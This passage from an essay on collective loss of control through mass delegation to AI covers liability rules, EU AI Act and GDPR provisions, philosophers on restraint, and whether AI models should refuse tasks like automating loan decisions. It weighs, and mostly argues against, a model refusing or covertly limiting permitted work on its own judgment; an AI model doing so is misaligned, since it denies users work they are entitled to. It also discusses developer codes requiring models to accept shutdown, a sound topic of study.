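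Each owner then pays nothing for the remaining 100 of harm, so slightly too many people will open factories. Cooter and Porat would correct this with a fixed charge for opening a factory, which is practical because factories are easy to see even when their discharge isn't.

The rule seems unfair, since it threatens to make people pay for what others do. Cooter and Porat answer that rational owners will meet the target, so the state never has to carry out the threat. That is hard to expect of five owners, and harder of fifty. The rule also fixes the total but not who should cut back, and each owner would prefer that the others did. If one owner is careless or insolvent, the four blameless ones could face a ruinous bill. Anyone who agrees with Feinberg that the state should penalise only those who exceed a fair share will find this hard to accept.

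Cooter and Porat set three conditions for using the rule. The authorities must be able to verify the total harm and calculate the best total, and there must not be too many contributors. Cooter and Porat rule out applying it to car accidents because there are too many drivers. Delegation across a whole society meets none of these conditions. No instrument measures the loss of collective control, nobody knows the best level of delegation, and the contributors include almost every organisation in the country.

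Liability also comes too late. Abelkop (2014), in *Tort Law as an Environmental Policy Instrument*, argues that lawsuits work well as a complement to environmental regulation but usually not by themselves, and treats the long delay before many harms appear as a distinctive feature of environmental cases. With delegation to AI, the delay could make liability useless, because a society that had lost the ability to correct its institutions might have no court left that could make anyone pay.

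In a small industry, the rule could still be useful if the target were a capacity instead of a harm. For example, a regulator might want the five banks that run a country's payments to have 500 people between them who could keep the system going by hand. It would hold a drill once a year, and if only 450 people could do the work, each bank would owe the cost of all 50 who were missing. This could work because the regulator can observe the total, there is a reason for the target, and five banks can talk to one another. But the regulator could presumably count each bank's people at the same drill, so giving each bank its own quota would be simpler and fairer.

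### What European law requires

The European Union has the most developed rules on human control of automated decisions, but they do not ration delegation. Article 14 of its AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, including those that decide eligibility for public benefits or assess creditworthiness. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, companies must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations.

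The duty does not yet apply. A set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect on 27 July 2026, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. It did not change the wording of Article 14, but it postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Those rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as benefits and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products such as lifts.

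One reason for the delay is that the technical standards were not ready. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) thinks that the Act requires too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments mostly provided more time.

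Even in full force, Article 14 would do little about accumulation. It applies to each system separately, so every bank in Europe could comply while AI took over lending decisions across the sector. It requires that people *can* intervene, but for most systems it does not say how often they must. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law can waive this requirement for police and border control.

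A government could go further and require people to review a minimum share of decisions. Suppose a benefits office has to check 5 per cent of its 100,000 claims a year, and each check takes half an hour. That is 2,500 hours of work, or less than two full-time jobs. This costs little and can catch a faulty system, but it keeps only two people in practice when the office needs 60. Checking is also duller than deciding. If the system errs once in 500 claims and a reviewer reads 50 a day, she will see a mistake about once every ten working days and will find it hard to stay alert in between. Giving people randomly chosen claims to decide in full, without showing them the system's answer, would preserve more skill per hour of work.

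The EU's general data protection law, the GDPR, comes closer to a prohibition. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that a machine makes alone if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it with safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. Under the exceptions for contracts and consent, the person can still demand that a human intervene. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily, which makes it harder for lenders to present a delegated decision as mere advice.

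The European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 in November 2025. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the article would list the conditions under which automated decisions are allowed instead of stating a right not to be subject to them. A company could also count an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objects that automated decisions could become the default in employment and credit, and human intervention a formality.

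The present text still applies. According to *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026), the member states agreed their negotiating position on the wider package on 21 October 2026, but the European Parliament, whose members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments, had not yet adopted its own.

Article 22 would be a weak defence of collective control even if the Commission withdrew its proposal. It gives each person a right over decisions about herself, and she can waive it. Most loan applicants will consent to an automated decision if it gets them an answer in a minute, and each gives up very little. Together, though, they remove the bank's reason to employ loan officers, so an applicant who refuses may find that nobody at the bank knows how to review her case.

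### Where a ban beats a ration

Some laws reserve a decision to people. Since January 2025, California has allowed health insurers to refuse treatment as medically unnecessary only if a doctor or other qualified health professional makes the decision. Insurers may still use software to approve claims, so patients can still get quick approvals. Germany's general law on administrative procedure lets a machine issue an official decision by itself only if a statute allows it and the decision involves no discretion. In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

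None of these rules would work better as a ration. Allowing a limited number of automated nuclear launches would make no sense, since a single one could be catastrophic. The German rule is different, because one automated exercise of discretion would probably do no damage. A ban is still more practical there, because an inspector can more easily establish that a machine has made such a decision than add up how much judgment a thousand of them took away.

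Criminal sentencing has the same feature and several others that favour a ban. The safe level of delegation may be close to zero, since citizens need to be able to hold someone responsible for a prison term. Judges are still available as a substitute, and delegation would save little compared with the cost of prisons. The limits on coercion hardly apply, since the state would be restricting its own courts.

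Feinberg's preference is easiest to defend where the work is routine and a single organisation can count it, as with the 100,000 benefit claims. Banning automation there would bring back delays and errors for claimants, and 12,000 human decisions would secure the same benefits as the ban. His preference can also be defended in private business, because a ban on automated lending would stop thousands of firms from doing something harmless in itself, and the evidence that their industry is near a threshold is much too weak to justify that. Requiring each large lender to keep enough staff to run its lending without automation would be a smaller burden, and it does not depend on knowing how much delegation a society can bear. It would still cost lenders money, so a legislature would need some evidence that the capacity was worth having.

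A ban on delegating the most important decisions to AI may also require rationing the delegation of minor ones. Judges learn by handling minor cases, and senior officials start as junior ones. If AI systems took over all the parking fines, small debts and first drafts, a country could run out of people qualified to pass prison sentences, even if the law reserved that decision for human judges.

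## What users, developers and AI systems should do where no limit exists

European law requires that people be able to oversee certain AI systems, and California allows only health professionals to make some insurance refusals, but neither law limits how many decisions people delegate to AI in total. A bank manager who lets an AI system approve small loans without a loan officer may be acting legally. If delegation becomes wrong only once a regulator issues permits, as Feinberg thought of pollution, she is also doing nothing wrong, though she might still owe other people something until then.

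### Restraint now and a regulator later

Kahn (2023), in *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization*, argues that people who can foresee a serious accumulative harm have two duties. Their main duty is to "collectivize", which means working with others to create or reform an institution that can prevent the harm reliably, fairly and efficiently. If serious harm is likely before such an institution can act, they also have a duty to hold back from contributing.

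To decide how far people must hold back, Kahn asks whether anyone could reasonably reject one moral rule in favour of another. She assumes that most people will follow a rule but some will not. The strictest rule would forbid every kind of act that sometimes adds up to harm. No well-off person could then move to a working-class neighbourhood, because poorer residents may have to leave if many well-off people move in. Kahn rejects this rule because milder ones could prevent the same harm.

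Parfit's early view suggests a much milder rule, under which only the smallest group whose restraint would prevent the harm has to hold back. In Kahn's example, 20 people release chemical A into a lake, 30 release chemical B and 40 release chemical C. Each chemical is harmless alone, but together they produce a gas that kills six people. Under this rule, only the 20 who release A must stop. Kahn objects that one careless person among them would be enough to cause the deaths, and that these 20 have done nothing to deserve the whole burden.

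We can put numbers on her worry about carelessness. Suppose each person who ought to stop does so with a probability of 95 per cent, independently of the others. If the duty falls on the 20 alone, the chance that nobody dies is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36 per cent.

If it falls on all 90, the gas forms only if someone carries on releasing each of the three chemicals, so the chance that nobody dies is

1 − (1 − 0.95²⁰)(1 − 0.95³⁰)(1 − 0.95⁴⁰) ≈ 56 per cent.

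The wider duty is safer, but it restrains 70 more people and still fails nearly half the time. This supports Kahn's view that restraint is a stopgap.

Kahn's own rule comes from Nefsky. People have reason to hold back if their act could help to cause the harm and enough restraint of that kind could still help to prevent it, even if their own act would not make the difference. The duty lapses when the harm is very unlikely, so a lone hiker may cross a wilderness that thousands of hikers would ruin. It also lapses when the harm is certain. Kahn exempts people with a strong reason to act, provided that the exemptions do not bring the harm back. For example, a city might ban petrol cars from its centre but exempt disabled drivers.

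An institution can do better than individuals acting separately because it can divide the burden, tell everyone which of several possible rules to follow, and assure them that others will follow it too. After finding out what would work, a person might help create one by joining a political party, petitioning the government or founding an organisation. Kahn does not settle whether the duty to help create an institution falls on contributors, on those who benefit, on those best able to help or on everyone. Once a fair institution is working, the duty of restraint ends, and people must obey its rules and monitor it.

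The bank manager could show restraint without giving up AI by keeping some loan officers deciding real cases while she presses her trade association and regulator for a common standard. A small lender that would go bankrupt if it kept them has the kind of strong reason that Kahn accepts as grounds for an exemption.

A parliament can legislate against smog however bad it gets, but mass delegation may weaken the parliament itself. The duty to build an institution is therefore most urgent while the harm still looks remote. A bank could also use the condition about certainty as an excuse, telling itself that people are certain to lose control whatever it does, but nobody knows enough about the threshold to justify that belief.

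### How much to ask of contributors

Lichtenberg argues in *Negative Duties, Positive Duties, and the “New Harms”* that avoiding harm can now take as much effort as giving aid, because ordinary purchases and journeys contribute to climate change and other distant harms. Avoiding harm has usually seemed easier than helping strangers, since most of us can get through life without killing or robbing anyone, but there is always another stranger to help. Now a conscientious person has to find out which of her acts contribute to distant harms and then break habits that suit her.

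Both burdens would be heavy for someone who wanted to delegate responsibly. Before asking an AI system to manage her savings, she would have to learn whether human advisers were losing their skills and whether her business mattered to them. Few people would do this once, let alone for every task.

Lichtenberg suggests measuring a person's duty by what his fair share would be. For example, an American might cut his carbon emissions to a level that would be sustainable if every American emitted that much. She leaves open whether he must do more when others do less, and thinks no one can prove how demanding morality should be.

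Nobody knows how much delegation is sustainable in total, so a household cannot calculate its fair share, though an organisation sometimes can. For example, a benefits office can work out how many claims its caseworkers must decide themselves to keep their skills, and reserve that many for them without waiting for a law. It seems reasonable to expect this of a public office with a secure budget.

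Collective rules also make good conduct easier. When San Francisco banned plastic bags from supermarkets, shoppers no longer had to research the question or remember to act on their principles at the till. Lichtenberg also thinks that $100 given to a well-chosen charity probably does more good than $100 spent on cutting one's own emissions. By similar reasoning, a manager who spends an afternoon helping to draft an industry standard probably does more for collective control than one who spends it writing a memo instead of delegating it to AI.

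Who should pay if the harm happens anyway is a separate question. In *Contribution to Collective Harms and Responsibility*, Jubb doubts that contributing to a harm is always enough to make someone liable. When shoppers switch to a new supermarket, they may together ruin the local grocers, but Jubb thinks society as a whole should support the grocers. To avoid liability, each shopper would have had to track the effects of everyone's shopping and plan her own around them.

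Factories that poison a river are different, because their owners can control their waste fairly cheaply, profit from not doing so, and can afford to repair the damage. In general, Jubb would make contributors pay only if they could have avoided contributing without much sacrifice, if paying would not cause them severe hardship, and if the threat of having to pay would not deter people from valuable activities. Each would then pay in proportion to their contribution. The factory owners would still have to pay even if the factories released four times as much waste as it took to kill the fish, because their liability depends on the control they had over their own waste.

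Someone who lets AI fill in her forms is like the shoppers. A large, profitable bank is more like a factory owner, unless competitors would drive it out of business if it kept its staff. An AI developer has more control than either and earns money from every use. But Jubb doubts that contribution is the right basis for liability when people act through complex organisations, because their individual contributions are hard to separate. Delegated decisions also lack a common unit for measuring contributions. He also points out that doctors who had to pay for all their mistakes would avoid risky treatments that patients need. Similarly, a developer that had to pay for every skill its users lost might withdraw its tools from understaffed clinics.

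Having delegated a decision to AI is therefore a poor reason to make someone pay compensation. The duties Kahn proposes can still hold, because they concern what people should do beforehand.

### One request and a rule for all of them

A user who delegates a decision makes one contribution. The AI model she uses gives much the same response to everyone who makes the same request, so its developer is in effect choosing a rule. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, describes Claude's decisions about how to respond as "more like policies than individual choices".

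Suppose a country has 10,000 offices that decide things like loans, benefits and licences. Its people lose collective control if more than 6,000 of these offices hand over their decisions to AI and keep nobody who could take those decisions back. Suppose also that 6,500 offices are about to do this, 2,000 of them with the same AI model.

| What happens | Offices that keep capable staff as a result | Offices that do not | Compared with the limit of 6,000 |
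|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 0 | 6,500 | 500 over |
| One office holds back | 1 | 6,499 | 499 over |
| The model refuses all 2,000 and no rival steps in | 2,000 | 4,500 | 1,500 under |
| The model refuses all 2,000 and 1,600 go to a rival | 400 | 6,100 | 100 over |
| The model helps but includes a human decision by default, and 600 offices keep it | 600 | 5,900 | 100 under |

Each office can truthfully say that it makes no difference, but the developer can't, because its rule may determine whether the country stays within the limit. When a harm is overdetermined, no single act can make the difference, but a large enough group of acts can.

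The number of users a developer influences does not by itself show that the developer should be stricter than a user. Suppose nobody knows how many offices are about to hand over their decisions, and every number from 5,001 to 8,000 is equally likely. One office that holds back has a 1 in 3,000 chance of preventing the loss of control, and a developer's rule that makes 600 offices hold back has a 1 in 5 chance. But the rule also imposes 600 times the burden. If restraint is worth the burden for the developer's users as a group, it is worth it on average for each of them, as Kagan's reasoning about expected harm implies. The developer's position differs most from a user's when the total is known to be well over the limit, because then only a large group can prevent the loss of control by holding back.

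The work of Yang and colleagues on simulated assistants also shows the danger of judging acts one at a time. They prove that the bystander ends up with less control than she would have beside a randomly acting assistant if

extra moves that help the user at her expense × smallest loss from each > her gains from everything else.

If an assistant makes 40 extra moves of this kind and each reduces her control by at least 0.05 bits, she loses at least 2 bits, which outweighs gains of 1.5 bits. The theorem covers one user and one bystander, but a developer could reason the same way about one model's effect on a whole society.

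Askell and colleagues suggest that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and ask what response would be best for all of them. If the message asks which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, most senders are curious or careful, the facts are easy to find, and Claude should probably answer. It should refuse a sufficiently dangerous task even if only one user in a million would misuse the help.

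This exercise is designed for aggregative harm, such as the harm from guns. Accumulative harm can come from helping all 1,000 senders, even if every one of them is honest and competent. A developer concerned about collective control would therefore have to ask what society would be like if the AI helped everyone who sent the request.

### The case against refusal

Suppose the bank manager asks a model to write software that approves or refuses small loans by itself. Her purpose is honest, and borrowers will get faster answers. The model could decline the request on the ground that too many other lenders are doing the same, but it has access to only one conversation, so it cannot tell how many lenders have automated or whether this bank has other loan officers.

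Askell and colleagues note that Anthropic can see patterns across many interactions that individual conversations may not reveal, and can write guidelines based on them. The model would then only have to apply a rule. But a developer knows mainly about its own customers, and has no better idea than anyone else where the threshold for harm is.

A more serious objection is that nobody has authorised the developer to ration anything. Feinberg left rationing to a public agency. A company that chose which lenders could automate would be making an important public decision that voters could not reverse, so it would be doing on a small scale what it hoped to prevent. Askell and colleagues compare Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but will not violate the safety codes that protect others. A contractor does not usually write those codes, and no code limits the total amount of automated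 lending.

The developer cannot avoid having a rule, since helping everyone who asks is also a rule and has effects on the same scale. But it matters who can overturn the result. The bank's board or its regulator can still stop a project that the model helps with, while neither has any say over the model's refusal.

Refusal would also distribute the burden unfairly. A model that refused every such request would impose a total ban on its own customers while leaving other models' customers unrestricted. If it refused every second request, it would treat identical lenders differently for no reason. Large banks could build their own systems, so most of the burden would fall on small lenders, which have the best claim to an exemption. Kahn's objection to singling out the 20 people who release chemical A applies here too.

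And the manager may use a rival's model instead. Lichtenberg discusses the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of George, a chemist who needs work but opposes chemical and biological weapons. A laboratory that researches them offers him a job, and if he declines, someone else will take it. Williams thought George still has a reason to decline, because each of us is specially responsible for our own actions.

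Lichtenberg finds this reasoning more persuasive when the act is wrong in itself. For acts that do harm only in combination, she appeals to fairness, since it is unfair to do what one thinks others ought not to do. A model asked to help design a nerve agent is in George's position, and a rival's willingness to help would not excuse helping. But automating one loan desk is not wrong in itself, and nobody knows how much automated lending would exceed a fair share. If most users would switch to a rival, refusing them achieves little and slows them down.

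Developers could stop users from switching to a competitor by agreeing to refuse the same requests. But a few companies would then be deciding how much a whole economy can automate, with no better mandate than one company has. Kahn's duty to collectivize suggests that developers should instead publish what they know about how much people delegate and support a public rule that also binds their competitors.

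### Options short of refusal

A model can help with the loan software and still protect some of the bank's ability to do without it. It could send proposed refusals to a loan officer and give her a random sample of applications to decide from scratch. The manager could remove either feature, which avoids most of the objection about authority. This approach can work even if most users decline it. In the invented example, 600 offices out of 2,000 were enough.

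The model should tell her what it has added. Askell and colleagues do not want Claude to give users a watered-down version of a task without telling them, or to check in more often than a simple task needs. Hiding a safeguard would also be at odds with its purpose of protecting people's control over their own institutions.

A warning takes even less effort. Telling the manager that she is contributing to the loss of collective control will probably annoy her and change nothing, since nearly all of that harm falls on other people. She has more reason to listen if the model points out that her last two experienced loan officers are near retirement, and that the bank will have no fallback if the software fails. But users soon learn to skip a warning that appears every time.

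There is a good case for AI systems declining a few requests whose effects would be hard to reverse. Examples include a court administrator asking an AI agent to destroy the only written procedures for deciding cases by hand, or a ministry asking for a system that none of its own officials could switch off. One such act can do much of the damage by itself, so the AI system does not need to know what anyone else is doing. Declining these requests would still allow nearly all useful automation.

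Many handovers become irreversible only gradually, though. If a benefits office automates its claims and then stops replacing caseworkers who leave, the original request won't show when the office will no longer be able to go back. The model would do more good by suggesting that the office try working without the software once a year.

### What Anthropic and Microsoft have written

Askell and colleagues list factors that should affect how much weight Claude gives a possible harm, including how likely, severe and reversible it is, how many people it affects, whether Claude is its immediate cause, and what difference Claude's action makes. The list has no separate entry for harm that builds up from many permitted acts. A model that applied it to the loan software might give the harm little weight because a rival would have written the software anyway. The passage about policies supports the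 opposite conclusion, and the list includes no rule for combining the two.

The document does recognise accumulation in the case of beliefs. Claude talks with so many people that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. Askell and colleagues therefore want Claude to encourage independent thinking, and to avoid excessive dependence on AI and a "homogenization of views". They also expect thinking in terms of policies to help with another kind of accumulation, in which a single user splits a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces.

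The general test for reliance on AI is whether the user would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, and Claude can then simply supply it. The test is sensible for individuals, but it cannot detect accumulative harm, because every manager in the country might be content with her own reliance on AI and still dislike the combined result.

The constitution also covers seizures of power, which have traditionally needed the cooperation of many soldiers, officials and citizens. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to help, as those people might have. Closer to gradual disempowerment is the constitution's warning that people could give AI systems important powers they cannot take back, even by accident. The warning supports caution about irrevocable handovers, but it does not cover what a model should do about a loan desk that its owner can still staff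 with people.

Microsoft published a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for public consultation in September 2026. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, called the code a constitution of sorts for the company's future models (Reuters, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the draft aims to keep meaningful human control over the development of superintelligence and is meant to guide Microsoft's models from 2027.

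THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that Microsoft's draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. The draft requires models to accept being shut down and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

These priorities protect people's power over a particular model. But even if a bank's lending software always obeyed, the bank might still employ nobody who could assess a loan without it. The consultation may help with the question of authority, because outsiders can object to the rules before Microsoft builds models around them, though Microsoft still decides which objections to accept.
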